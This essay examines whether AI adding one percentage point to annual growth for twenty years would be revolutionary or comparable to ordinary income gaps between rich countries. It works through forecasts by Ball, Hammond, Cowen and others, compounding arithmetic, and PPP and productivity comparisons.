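# Would one extra percentage point of growth a year for twenty years be a singularity or an ordinary gap between rich countries?

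## What is the dispute, and who takes which side?

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. Dividing GDP by the population and removing the effect of price changes gives real GDP per person, the usual measure of how rich a country is on average. In the United States, real GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. It fell in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War, but the economist Timothy Taylor observes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that 2% describes the whole period well.

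Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence to raise economic growth, and many of their guesses fall between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points a year. The dispute is about what one extra point would amount to if it lasted for twenty years. Some writers regard that as a break in economic history. Others reply that the country would end up about a fifth richer than it would have been otherwise, and that some rich countries are already that far ahead of others.

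If growth goes from 2% to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, or 50 per cent. A rise of one per cent would take it only from 2% to 2.02%. People who write about AI often say it will "add 1%" when they mean one percentage point. The extra point also needs a baseline, which is the path the economy would have followed without it. For a rich country, the natural choice is growth of 2% a year in GDP per person. Total GDP usually grows somewhat faster because the population grows too, and forecasters do not always make clear which measure they are using.

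The 2% baseline applies to frontier economies, which already use the best methods available and can grow faster only by finding new ones. Poorer countries can grow by copying existing methods, which economists call catch-up growth. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of Japan after the Second World War, whose GDP at least doubled every decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year. One more point would hardly stand out in a country growing that fast. At the frontier, it would raise a growth rate that, by Barak's account, stayed roughly the same through the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine, the computer and the Internet.

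A euro buys more in Lisbon than in Amsterdam, so unadjusted incomes overstate how much better off the Dutch are than the Portuguese. Comparisons between countries therefore also need to correct for differences in prices, which economists do using a method called purchasing power parity (PPP).

In economics, a singularity is growth that speeds up without bound, which Aghion, Jones and Jones mention as one of the extreme possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Transformative AI, another term used in the dispute, is AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a version of this definition in which AI drives world output to grow by 20% to 30% a year. One extra percentage point is far below either, yet people who expect roughly that much often call it enormous.

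### The exchange of March 2025

In March 2025, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said he expected AI to add roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual GDP growth, on average, for about twenty years starting in the late 2020s. He called this "*wildly* optimistic and bullish" and said he did not believe in scenarios of 10% growth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked how this fitted with superintelligence, by which he meant AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. He wanted to know whether Ball thought that even such a system could not make the economy grow by 10% a year, or that no such system would exist.

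Ball chose the second answer, and his argument depended on the word "everything". He argued that a machine that can do 100% of what people do is radically different from one that can do 80%, 95% or even 99%, because the remaining tasks, which AI does not improve, become bottlenecks that limit the total. He expected "Baumol issues", named after the economist William Baumol. Baumol observed that when some goods become cheap to produce, spending shifts towards those that do not, so the slow parts of an economy count for more and more in its average.

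Kokotajlo then asked for examples of things at which AI would still be worse than the best humans in twenty years. Ball named giving massages, running for president, knowing facts about the world that are not on the internet, performing Shakespeare, tasting food and saying sorry. Better sensors and hands might let a machine taste food or give a massage, but people may refuse to accept an apology or a presidential candidacy from a machine, however well it performs. This difference matters for a twenty-year forecast because improving technology removes the first kind of obstacle but may never remove the second. Ball did not say in the exchange how much of GDP either kind of task makes up.

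Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, took a middle position. He shared Ball's expectation "at least into the early 2030s", while companies and institutions work through the practical obstacles. After that, given strong artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the whole range of human mental work) and mass-produced robots, he saw no theoretical reason why the world economy should not grow by 10% to 20% a year. He expected this growth to carry the world quickly to a much higher plateau, not to continue indefinitely.

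Hammond reasons from the Solow–Swan model, the standard textbook account of growth. Its common form is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and A is productivity. Hammond treats AGI as a sudden jump in A. The return on an additional machine rises in proportion to A, so doubling A doubles that return. The existing capital stock is then far too small, so investment surges and even the richest country grows like a developing one until its capital catches up with its technology. Then growth slows again. Barak similarly asks whether AI will be for today's rich countries what the frontier was for post-war Japan.

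Ball more or less agreed. He answered that he had meant only the software when he said "AI". He had not thought carefully about the economics of robots, and with them 10% growth was "certainly" imaginable, particularly in China, where he thought there were fewer legal obstacles to building things. This narrows the gap between the two men considerably, because Ball's 1.5 to 2.5 points are a forecast for software alone, while Hammond's 10% to 20% is for software and robots together, at a later date. Hammond was also talking about the whole world. A reader commented on the exchange that the G7 countries produce about 30% of world output, so if all the gains from AI fell there, one point on world growth would mean more than three points on theirs.

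Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On not feeling the AGI* (2025) that serious people put out very low estimates and then call them wildly optimistic. He conceded that the estimates are optimistic compared with what most economists expect, but he thought that was the wrong standard. He pointed instead to a model from the research group Epoch AI, which on its default settings produces roughly 30% of additional growth a year, though he noted that it leaves out regulation and other social friction. He compared leaving robots out of the forecast to thinking about the steam engine without railroads. Even without robots, he expected more growth than Ball did. He reported that the AI model Claude, asked about automating 80% of non-physical tasks, had estimated about 5.5 points of extra growth a year, though a single chatbot answer is weak evidence for such a number.

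Mowshowitz wrote that twenty years of growth at Ball's forecast rate would lift Portugal to about where the Netherlands is now, or China to the level of Romania, and he asked whether anyone found so small a change believable. He granted that one could arrive at about 2% a year by assuming that AI stalls before it reaches superintelligence, businesses adopt it slowly, and robotics stays mostly unsolved, but he considered these assumptions pessimistic and would not call the result wildly optimistic.

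The comparison fits Ball's range, which starts above one extra percentage point of growth a year. A fair comparison for one point would use two countries whose incomes are closer together.

### Cowen's half point

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects a smaller boost to growth than Ball does but describes its effects in even larger terms. In 2023 he guessed that advanced AI would raise American growth by a quarter to half a percentage point a year. By autumn 2024 he had settled on half a point, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over thirty or forty years this would "transform the entire world", although "in any given year, we won't so much notice it." He gave the example of a drug that might arrive in ten years instead of twenty, which makes an immense difference in the long run but doesn't feel like a revolution at the time.

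Cowen (2025) repeated the forecast in February 2025, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He calls the extra half point of growth "very much a guess". He says that compounding makes the world "very different a few decades out", but that people who do not follow the news closely will not necessarily see large changes from one year to the next. In May 2026 he still forecast 2.5% growth instead of 2%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. His main reason for not expecting more is that government, health care, higher education and other slow adopters make up so much of the economy.

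Cowen says he takes his view of what AI models can do from the people who build them, and his view of how fast technologies spread from the people who study that, so his forecast doesn't come from doubts about the technology. This is also why his figure has hardly moved while the models have improved a great deal. His position is consistent, but that also makes the forecast hard to check. American growth varies by more than half a point from year to year for many reasons, so if Cowen is right that nobody will notice the difference, it will be some time before anyone can confirm it.

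His claim about a "very different" world can also mean either different from today or different from a future without AI. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), his example starts from an American income per person of about $80,000. After fifty years, this reaches almost $215,000 at 2% growth and almost $275,000 at 2.5%. The gap is large, but the extra half point adds only about $60,000, while about $135,000 of the increase would have come without AI. The world in this example is very different from today's, and after fifty years it is a little more than a quarter richer than it would have been without AI.

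### One comparison, two opposite arguments

Mowshowitz compared countries to show that Ball's forecast was too low, but the same comparison works just as well for someone who wants to play AI down. They could argue that Portugal and the Netherlands are both prosperous European democracies, and that life in one is not a different historical era from life in the other. If two decades of AI only close a gap of that size, then AI is one more useful technology rather than a revolution.

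Both sides accept the arithmetic and agree that the gap is an ordinary one. The person playing AI down trusts the forecast and concludes that AI won't be revolutionary, while Mowshowitz is sure that it will be and so rejects the forecast. His question about plausibility is therefore persuasive only to a reader who already believes that AI will soon outdo people at nearly everything, and Ball had just said that he did not believe this. Ball could accept the comparison, since to him it only describes his forecast.

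One can also deny that the gap is small. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise readers to ask how much richer a country will be in fifteen years before working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in fifteen years sounds like a great deal, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, yet they suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years than double digits, and say that this "would already be massive". That is two or three points above the present rate, so Ball has support from these economists when he calls a similar number wildly optimistic. On the other side, Moll and Imas list Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% and beyond.

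The comparison leaves out how a country would cross the gap. Portugal could become as rich as the Netherlands by adopting methods the Dutch already use. The Netherlands has far less to copy, and the United States has even less. The same income gain is therefore harder to achieve at the frontier, and Hammond in effect argues that AGI would remove this difference by giving the leading countries something to catch up with.

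A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that people treat a growth forecast as a sign of how much the forecaster believes in the technology, when "Will there be explosive growth?" is "a poor proxy" for whether AI will transform the economy. The exchange between Kokotajlo and Ball supports this objection, since Kokotajlo first responded to Ball's number by asking what Ball thought AI would be able to do.

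The dispute seems to extend well beyond these few people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares the expectations of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year, against typical forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. That puts them close to Cowen. The experts forecast growth of around 4% in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. This is roughly Ball's range, although Ball left out the physical abilities that this scenario includes. If Mowshowitz is right that such forecasts are too low for the technology assumed, most of the experts have made the same mistake.

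## How much richer would the extra point make a country?

Suppose income per person is 100 today. At 2% growth it is 102 after one year, 104.04 after two and 148.6 after twenty, because each year's growth builds on the previous year's income. At 3% it is 180.6 after twenty years, so the extra point makes the country about 21.5% richer (180.6 / 148.6 = 1.215). Adding up twenty extra points without compounding would give 20%, so compounding adds only about 1.5 percentage points over two decades, though it adds far more over a century.

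The economist Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, puts American GDP per person at around $90,000. Twenty years of 2% growth would raise that to about $134,000 in today's prices, and twenty years of 3% growth would raise it to about $163,000, a difference of about $29,000 per person in the twentieth year.

The size of the lead hardly depends on how fast the country would have grown without AI. If that growth rate is g, the lead after twenty years is ((1 + g + 0.01) / (1 + g))^20 − 1. This comes to 22.0% if the economy would not otherwise have grown, 21.8% if it would have grown at 1% a year, and 20.4% if it would have grown at 7%, the pace of post-war Japan. People who disagree about a country's growth without AI can therefore agree on roughly how much richer the extra point would make it. It also makes little difference whether a forecaster means total GDP or GDP per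 person, as long as AI does not change the size of the population.

Over twenty years, the extra income totals about 2.9 times what the country earns in a year today, or roughly $260,000 per American. Less than a quarter of that comes in the first decade, because the country is only 1% richer than it would otherwise have been after the first year and 10% richer after the tenth.

The gain can also be measured in years. At 2% growth, income would take almost thirty years to reach 180.6, so the extra point brings the country to that income about ten years early. Unlike the percentage gain, the number of years saved depends heavily on the baseline growth rate. An economy that would otherwise grow at 1% a year reaches its new income twenty years early, while one that would otherwise grow at 7% reaches it less than three years early. For comparison, a decade of 20% annual growth would bring an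 economy that otherwise grows at 2% to its new income about 82 years early.

A country that is ten years ahead in income is not necessarily ten years ahead in anything else. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) models a burst of progress as shifting the whole curve of living standards earlier, and argues that the lead should last even if the burst does not. This model assumes that all kinds of progress advance together. The essay notes that if only some fields advance, the others may hold them back. A country that used AI to reach its 2056 income in 2046 would not have the roads or laws of 2056, and it might have software that, without AI, nobody would have written even by 2056.

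The same arithmetic for other amounts of extra growth, on a 2% baseline, gives the following results after twenty years.

| Extra growth per year | Income (today = 100) | Lead over baseline | Years early | Total extra income, in years of today's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – | – | – |
| Half a point | 164 | 10% | 5 | 1.4 |
| One point | 181 | 21.5% | 10 | 2.9 |
| Two points | 219 | 47% | 20 | 6.2 |

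Ball's forecast of 1.5 to 2.5 points would give a country a lead of 34% to 62%. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cites a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI might add about 0.1 points a year over the next few years. Harford says this may not be enough to notice. If it continued for twenty years, it would make a country 2% richer.

### If the extra growth builds up slowly

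All these figures assume that growth jumps to its new rate in the first year and stays there, but Moll and Imas point out that a rise in growth will come gradually. If the extra growth climbs in a straight line from zero in the first year to a full point in the twentieth, it averages half a point, so the country ends up only about 10% richer, the same as with a steady half point. The extra income adds up to less than with a steady half point, just under one year's worth instead of 1.4, because even more of it comes in the last few years.

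The extra growth would have to climb to two points by year twenty to reach the full 21.5% by this slower route. Ball specified an average of one point a year, but a forecaster who expects AI to be adding a point a year by the 2040s may be predicting only half as large a gain.

### Level effects and growth effects

The long-run consequences are very different depending on whether growth falls back to 2% after the twenty years or stays at 3%. A fall back to 2% would leave the economy permanently larger but growing no faster than before, which economists call a level effect. A lasting rise to 3% would be a growth effect. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, calls the distinction fundamental to thinking about policy and complains that even sophisticated discussions leave it unclear which effect is meant.

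A level effect is easy to mistake for a lasting rise in growth because it raises the growth rate while it is happening. Lucas takes the case of a country that removes an inefficiency that reduces its output by 5%, an amount he describes as enormous. If the improvement takes ten years, growth will be about half a percentage point higher in each of those years and then return to its previous rate. In the same way, a one-off gain of 21.5% that arrived in equal yearly steps over twenty years would look exactly like growth of 3% a year instead of 2%.

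Clancy compares a level effect to a runner who sprints briefly and then returns to the old pace, but stays ahead of where they would have been without the sprint. In his example, American growth is 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year. This makes everyone 0.1% richer permanently, a gain worth $90 in the first year. One extra percentage point a year for twenty years is a boost ten times as large that lasts twenty times as long.

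If growth returns to 2% in year 21, the lead stays at 21.5% and the country remains ten years ahead of its old path. The gap in dollars still widens as incomes grow, from $29,000 per person in year twenty to about $52,000 in year fifty. If the extra point continues instead, the lead reaches 63% after fifty years and 165% after a hundred.

Economist Writing Every Day's *The Cumulative Effect of Small Changes in Economic Growth* (2024) considers the reverse case, in which America grew by one point less every year from 1800. Actual growth averaged 1.42% a year up to 2022, which multiplied income about 23 times. At 0.42%, income would have risen only about two and a half times, leaving Americans today with roughly a ninth of what they have. That is far more than an ordinary gap between rich countries, but it took 222 years to build up. Twenty years of the same shortfall would have lowered income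 by about 18%.

GDP figures for the first twenty years cannot show which case a country is in, because incomes are the same in both until then. The evidence has to come from what caused the growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether generative AI resembles the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in, and productivity rose faster while firms were installing it. Once every workplace had it, output per hour was permanently higher but grew no faster than before.

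The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to further inventions. Factories that had driven their machines by belts from a single engine could now put a motor wherever they needed one, and firms then redesigned their buildings and methods. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, so growth stays high as long as new ones keep arriving. The microscope made research itself more productive, which they regard as a source of sustained faster growth.

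They find that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. This is the best reason among these works for expecting more than a light bulb, but it is a judgement about the kind of technology AI is and doesn't measure how much AI adds. Their conclusion is also fairly cautious. They call the finding an encouraging sign that AI will raise the level of productivity, and say that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level.

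Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, forecasts that AI will raise the level of GDP but have almost no lasting effect on its growth rate. Writing for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, he estimates that AI could affect tasks worth 40% of American GDP. He assumes that firms will find 23% of those tasks worth automating, which is a little under 10% of GDP, rising to about 15% over two decades. On those tasks, he expects AI to cut labour costs by 25% at first and by 40% eventually. He multiplies the share of GDP by the saving to get the total gain, and bases the speed of adoption on past technologies.

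On this path AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and a maximum of about 0.2 in the early 2030s. The boost then fades as firms run out of tasks worth automating. By 2035 the economy is 1.5% larger than it would have been without AI, and the gap grows to nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points a year remains, because the industries that use AI most tend to grow faster and come to make up more of the economy.

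Much of this result follows from how Arnon sets up the problem. A firm can save the cost of a given task only once, so a model that counts savings on a limited set of tasks must produce growth that fades. Arnon acknowledges that the estimate leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, and Baily and colleagues look to innovation for a longer-lasting effect. His forecast is therefore good evidence about what AI would do as a labour-saving tool, but no evidence on whether it will speed up discovery.

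*Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes a projection that combines a one-off gain in output with faster growth. In it, AI makes people who do mental work 30% more productive, and because such work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18% once. Faster innovation then raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, from 1.5% to 2.5%. After twenty years output has nearly doubled, while the baseline has risen by about a third, which puts output about 44% above the baseline. The one-off 18% contributes almost as much to this gap as the twenty years of extra growth.

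### Which of the two do the forecasters mean?

Ball's forecast in *On not feeling the AGI* covers "a period of about 20 years". Read literally, it is a level effect, though he did not say in that exchange what he expected afterwards. The rapid rise to a higher plateau that Hammond describes is also a level effect, but a far larger one.

Cowen, by contrast, assumes the extra growth continues. In his fifty-year example on Marginal Revolution, an extra half point of growth a year adds about $60,000 to income per person by the end, and he notes that the gap keeps widening. If the extra half point stopped after twenty years, the gap in year fifty would be only about $22,000. A full extra point for all fifty years would make it about $135,000.

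An extra half point of growth a year for forty years would make a country a little over 21% richer than it would otherwise have been, nearly the same gain as from an extra point for twenty years. Cowen told Patel that half a point would transform the world over thirty or forty years, which amounts to a gain of 16% to 22% over the baseline. Others consider this gain no larger than an ordinary difference between rich countries. We can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right, but whichever one we accept should apply to both half a point for forty years and one point for twenty.

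### Levels before rates

Moll and Imas suspect that most people would forecast much slower growth if they first asked how much richer a country will be in fifteen years. Growth of 16.6% a year, for example, would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. They use the exercise to argue against forecasts of double-digit growth, but it is just as helpful for lower growth rates. After fifteen years, a country would be 56% richer with 3% annual growth and 35% richer with 2%.

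Their question compares the future with the present, so the answer includes growth that would have happened anyway. A country that doubles its income in fifteen years ends up about 49% richer than it would have been with 2% annual growth.

The length of time matters as much. Clancy quotes an article by Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, in which growth of 1% a year makes children 35% better off than their parents by adulthood, while 3% makes them about two and a half times as well off. The gap is so large partly because it reflects two extra points over about thirty years. One extra point over the same period, 3% instead of 2%, would make children 2.4 times as rich as their parents instead of 1.8 times, an improvement of about a third. Harford's example of 7% growth would make them eight times as rich. The textbook chapter *Economic Growth* overstates the effect when it says that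 one percentage point can separate stagnation from prosperity within a generation, since an economy that grows by 1% a year instead of standing still is only about 35% richer after thirty years.

Comparing income levels makes it easy to overlook how hard it is to raise a whole economy's growth rate. Lucas's favourite illustration comes from Edward Denison, who in 1961 listed ways to make the United States grow faster and estimated the most each could contribute. Eliminating all crime and rehabilitating all criminals would have added at most 0.03 percentage points.

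## Is the gain like the gap between two rich countries?

Germany would have to become 21% richer to match the United States, as would the Netherlands to match Switzerland. An extra percentage point of growth a year for twenty years would produce a lead of almost exactly that size, 21.5%. The gaps between these countries are calculated from the International Monetary Fund's estimates of GDP per person for 2026, at purchasing power parity. The table below shows those estimates next to the same incomes at market exchange rates. The last column gives output per hour of work in 2023, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

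| Country | GDP per person, PPP | GDP per person, market exchange rates | GDP per hour worked, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | $106,900 | $124,500 | $101 |
| United States | $95,200 | $95,200 | $97 |
| Netherlands | $88,200 | $78,500 | $94 |
| Germany | $78,700 | $65,700 | $94 |
| France | $68,900 | $51,400 | $88 |
| Britain | $68,500 | $61,100 | $78 |
| Japan | $59,700 | $35,400 | $56 |
| Portugal | $53,000 | $34,800 | $59 |

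No other pair among these eight differs by 20% to 25% in GDP per person at PPP, but a longer list has more such pairs. The United States is also 21% ahead of Austria, Belgium and Sweden, Canada is 20% ahead of New Zealand, and Italy is 25% ahead of Portugal. In the World Bank's slightly older figures, the American lead over Germany is 19% and the Swiss lead over the Netherlands is 17%, so the match with 21.5% is less exact than it looks.

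Some countries, such as Ireland, are no use for this comparison. Ireland's GDP per person is almost $150,000, more than twice Britain's, largely because multinational companies book their profits and hold their patents there. Ireland's own adjusted measure of national income was only 57% of its GDP in 2024, according to the OECD.

The percentage gap also depends on which country is the base. The United States is 21% ahead of Germany, which puts Germany 17% behind the United States, because the same difference is a smaller share of the larger income. Writers on Europe's economic troubles usually say how far Europe is behind, so their percentages are smaller than the ones here.

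### Does Portugal and the Netherlands fit Ball's forecast?

*On not feeling the AGI*, by Mowshowitz, compares the gain Ball predicts to the gap between the Netherlands and Portugal, where the Netherlands is 66% ahead. Ball's 1.5 to 2.5 extra points a year would produce a lead of 34% to 62%, so this gap is slightly too large even for the top of the range, and matching it would take about 2.6 extra points. Mowshowitz's other pair, China and Romania, fits better, with a gap of 56%. Among the eight countries, the best match for the middle of Ball's range is Japan and the Netherlands (48%), and the best match for the bottom is Germany and Switzerland (36%). Mowshowitz did say "roughly", and he was trying to show how little Ball was predicting, so choosing a wide gap was generous to Ball.

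The comparison only works between two versions of Portugal at the same date, one with the extra growth and one without. At 2% a year, Portugal would reach about $79,000 per person in twenty years without help from AI, which is Germany's income today. One extra point would take it to about $96,000, slightly above the American level today. Ball's range would take it to between $105,000 and $128,000. Someone living in Portugal through those twenty years would see incomes rise by much more than today's income gap with the Netherlands, though a large part of the rise would have happened anyway.

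### How much depends on the measure?

The gaps vary a great deal with the measure used. This table shows how far the first country in each pair is ahead of the second.

| Pair | Per person, PPP | Per person, market exchange rates | Per hour worked, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Germany | 21% | 45% | 3% |
| Switzerland and Netherlands | 21% | 59% | 7% |
| United States and France | 38% | 85% | 10% |
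| United States and Britain | 39% | 56% | 24% |
| Netherlands and Portugal | 66% | 126% | 59% |

Market exchange rates make all of these gaps wider. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* reports that switching to PPP more than doubled the dollar value of Poland's and Hungary's GDP in 2023. The average American is 2.7 times as rich as the average Japanese at market rates, but 1.6 times as rich at PPP. The extra point is growth in real output, so PPP is the better match. With market rates, the pair to use would instead be the United States and the Netherlands, which are 21% apart at those rates but only 8% apart at PPP.

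The last column, output per hour worked, supports the comparison less well. An hour of work produces nearly as much in Germany as in the United States, and nearly as much in the Netherlands as in Switzerland, so the gaps in the two pairs that fitted best almost disappear. The gap between Portugal and the Netherlands hardly changes. The pairs that are a fifth to a quarter apart in output per hour all involve Britain, which is behind Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

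### The case that the gain is ordinary

An engineer who moves from Stuttgart to Detroit, or from Rotterdam to Basel, will probably earn more and will have to learn a new health insurance system. The phones, hospitals and most jobs will be familiar. This is only an everyday observation, but anyone who calls a gain of a fifth a new era has to explain what puts American life in a later era than German life.

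A good part of each gap also has nothing to do with how advanced a country is. Bunel, Clymo and colleagues, in *Revisiting the European performance gap vis-à-vis the United States*, split GDP per person into four factors:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours per worker × share of working-age people with a job × share of the population that is of working age

Measured at 2015 prices, Germany's output per person was 23% below that of the United States in 2023, but its output per hour was only 10% below. France was 33% behind per person and 14% behind per hour. In both countries, the largest part of the gap came from working fewer hours, and lower output per hour explained a little over a third. Italy, by contrast, was 36% behind per person and 28% behind per hour, so most of its gap came from lower output per hour.

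The average German worker works fewer than 1,400 hours a year and the average French or Dutch worker fewer than 1,500, compared with roughly 1,800 in the United States. The OECD cautions that countries count hours differently and that self-reported figures tend to be too high, but measurement problems are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The economist Dean Baker points to the five or six weeks of holiday that are standard in Europe and calls shorter hours "a value choice", not a sign of a weaker economy.

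That is fair for holidays but less fair for people who cannot find work. Bunel and colleagues say France still has room to raise the share of its people in jobs, compared with both Germany and the United States. They add that newly employed workers tend to be less productive than average. A country where fewer people work may therefore look more productive per hour than it would if everyone who wanted a job had one.

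The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow tried to build a single measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. In *Welfare Across Countries and Time*, an earlier version of their work, they ask what fraction of American consumption would leave someone as well off as in France, if that person kept American working hours, life expectancy and inequality. They use expected utility, the average benefit to a person who might end up anywhere in the income distribution. Inequality lowers it because an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one.

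France's consumption was 66% of the American level. Its longer lives, greater leisure and lower inequality each added roughly ten points, bringing its welfare to 94%. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* gives the published paper's starting point as 60%, and three additions of about the same size would bring France to around 90%. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* reports that Western Europe as a whole has about 67% of American income but about 85% of American welfare. For poorer countries, the correction usually lowers welfare relative to income, because people there die younger and incomes are less equal.

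Equitable Growth stresses that the measure's results depend on the model, although they held up when Jones and Klenow tried other assumptions. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, add that the measure uses data from a single year and assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed, so it handles periods of transition badly. Twenty years of unusually fast growth would be such a period.

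These findings explain why the gap between two rich countries can feel small, but they don't show that the gain from AI would feel small too. The French have lower incomes than Americans, but they have more holidays and live longer. If AI raised Americans' incomes and consumption by 21.5% and changed nothing else, including their holidays and lifespans, their welfare on Jones and Klenow's scale would also rise by 21.5%. That is two to four times the American lead over France on the same scale, which is only about 6% to 11%.

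The same applies to working hours. An American who produced 21.5% more per hour could match today's output in about 1,490 hours a year instead of 1,810, working French or Dutch hours for an American income. For this reason, Britain and Germany are a better comparison than Germany and the United States, at least if AI doesn't change hours or employment. Germans produce a fifth more per hour than the British, but it would be hard to argue that they live in a different age, so the gain still looks ordinary in this comparison.

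### A fifth that economists cannot agree on

The United States has already made a similar gain relative to Europe. The OECD calculates that output per hour has grown by 1.8% a year in the United States since 1995 and by 1.1% in the European Union. At constant prices, EU output per hour fell from about 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024. American output per hour therefore rose by about a fifth relative to Europe's in 24 years.

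The economist Paul Krugman, in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, doubts that Europe has fallen behind in any sense that matters. Measured at each year's prices, the output of an hour of work in the euro area was worth 86% of that of an American hour in 2000 and 87% in 2024. He uses an example of two industries to explain how this ratio can hold steady while measured growth is faster in the United States. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information technology and not at all elsewhere, and that this industry makes up a tenth of the American economy and none of Europe's. Measured growth is then 1% a year in the United States and zero in Europe. But competition forces the technology firms to pass their gains on as lower prices, and Europeans can buy the cheaper products too, so the value of an hour's output in Europe relative to the United States does not change.

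Krugman's example has one extra percentage point of growth a year. After twenty years, American output would be 22% higher at the original prices, but the gap in purchasing power between the two places would be unchanged.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, reply that his method cannot measure growth. PPP compares prices in different places at one moment, while a national price index follows prices in one place over time. A chain of yearly PPP comparisons uses new prices each year, so if a country doubles its output of computers while the world price halves, the chain records no increase. They prefer the standard figures, in which output per hour grew by 1.93% a year in the United States and 0.85% in France. They also reject the idea that the American lead helps both sides equally, saying that it has raised wages and profits in the United States.

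The two sides agree that measured productivity has grown more slowly in Europe for three decades, but they disagree about whether this has left Europeans worse off relative to Americans. Aghion and his co-authors are right that cheaper computers are real progress that a measure of growth should count. But as Krugman points out, such progress need not make the country that produces the computers much richer than the countries that buy them.

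Leading economists still dispute what a relative gain of about a fifth amounted to, even though they could observe it as it happened. Their disagreement is useful evidence for someone who thinks the gain from AI would be ordinary. A gain of that size still matters, however. Aghion and colleagues point out that productivity growth pays for higher wages, the welfare state and rearmament. A government with a fifth less income than it might have had will notice the shortfall when it draws up a budget.

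### What rich countries share

The comparison between countries has a weakness that better statistics cannot fix, which is that rich countries have access to almost all the same goods and technology. Krugman remarks that the United States and northern Europe both make extensive use of modern technology, and that neither is obviously more sophisticated. Americans have "more stuff", in his words, such as bigger houses and cars, and Europeans have more time. A German hospital can buy the same scanner as an American one, and a Portuguese company can run the same software as a Dutch one. The richer country can afford more of these things or uses them better.

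Growth at the frontier is different, because there is nobody to copy. Germany can look to the United States, where income is 21% higher, but the United States has no comparable model. Norway is 22% ahead of the United States, but it owes much of its lead to oil and gas, and Switzerland is only 12% ahead. No large country today has an income near what Americans would reach in twenty years, with or without the extra point. Most of the gain from the extra point would have to come from methods and products that nobody uses yet, or from far wider use of ones that are new now.

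This is a strong objection to treating the two kinds of gap as the same, but it slightly overstates how similar rich countries are, because they can all buy the same technology but do not all use it equally well. Bunel and colleagues applied American productivity growth to each French industry from 2000 to 2019 and found that computers and electrical equipment, communications, and IT services together explained 68% of the difference between the two countries. Shops, wholesalers and administrative services also contributed, because American firms in those industries came to rely more on IT. Aghion and colleagues say that digital tools spread too slowly in Europe, where markets are fragmented and firms stay small. Even Krugman, who thinks Europe has generally done well at using technology developed elsewhere, accepts that its fragmented market has held back adoption in some cases.

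Part of the gap between France and the United States comes from how fully each country uses tools that both can buy. The gain from AI could have the same source. If firms mainly use AI to do existing work at lower cost, as in Arnon's forecast, a country whose GDP ended up a fifth higher would look much like today's richer neighbour, with more of the same goods and services and fewer people needed to produce each one. But if AI mainly speeds up research, as Baily and colleagues think it may, the country would also have medicines and materials that no neighbour has. GDP growth could be the same in both cases, so we can't judge the comparison from the percentage alone.

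Someone who considers the gain ordinary can accept all this and still reply that rich countries have always grown by finding new methods, and that ordinary growth of 2% a year already depends on them. The extra point brings the country to its new income ten years early. If those ten years contain no more discoveries than a usual decade, the country gets an ordinary decade's worth of new methods early. Most adults have lived through several such decades and seen new drugs and machines arrive in each, but few would say that each one produced a different kind of society.

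I find this reply harder to dismiss than the comparison between countries, because it compares one period of invention with another.

Comparing the gain to a gap between two rich countries leaves out the pace of change. The country would go through about thirty years' worth of ordinary change in twenty, so schools, courts and people in mid-career would have a third less time to adjust to each step. This pace is faster than rich countries are used to, but far slower than a century of change in a decade.

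The reply also assumes the usual mixture of improvements. If AI sped up software but hardly affected housing, income might still rise by 21.5%, but the result would not resemble any ordinary decade or Switzerland.

### If every rich country gains at once

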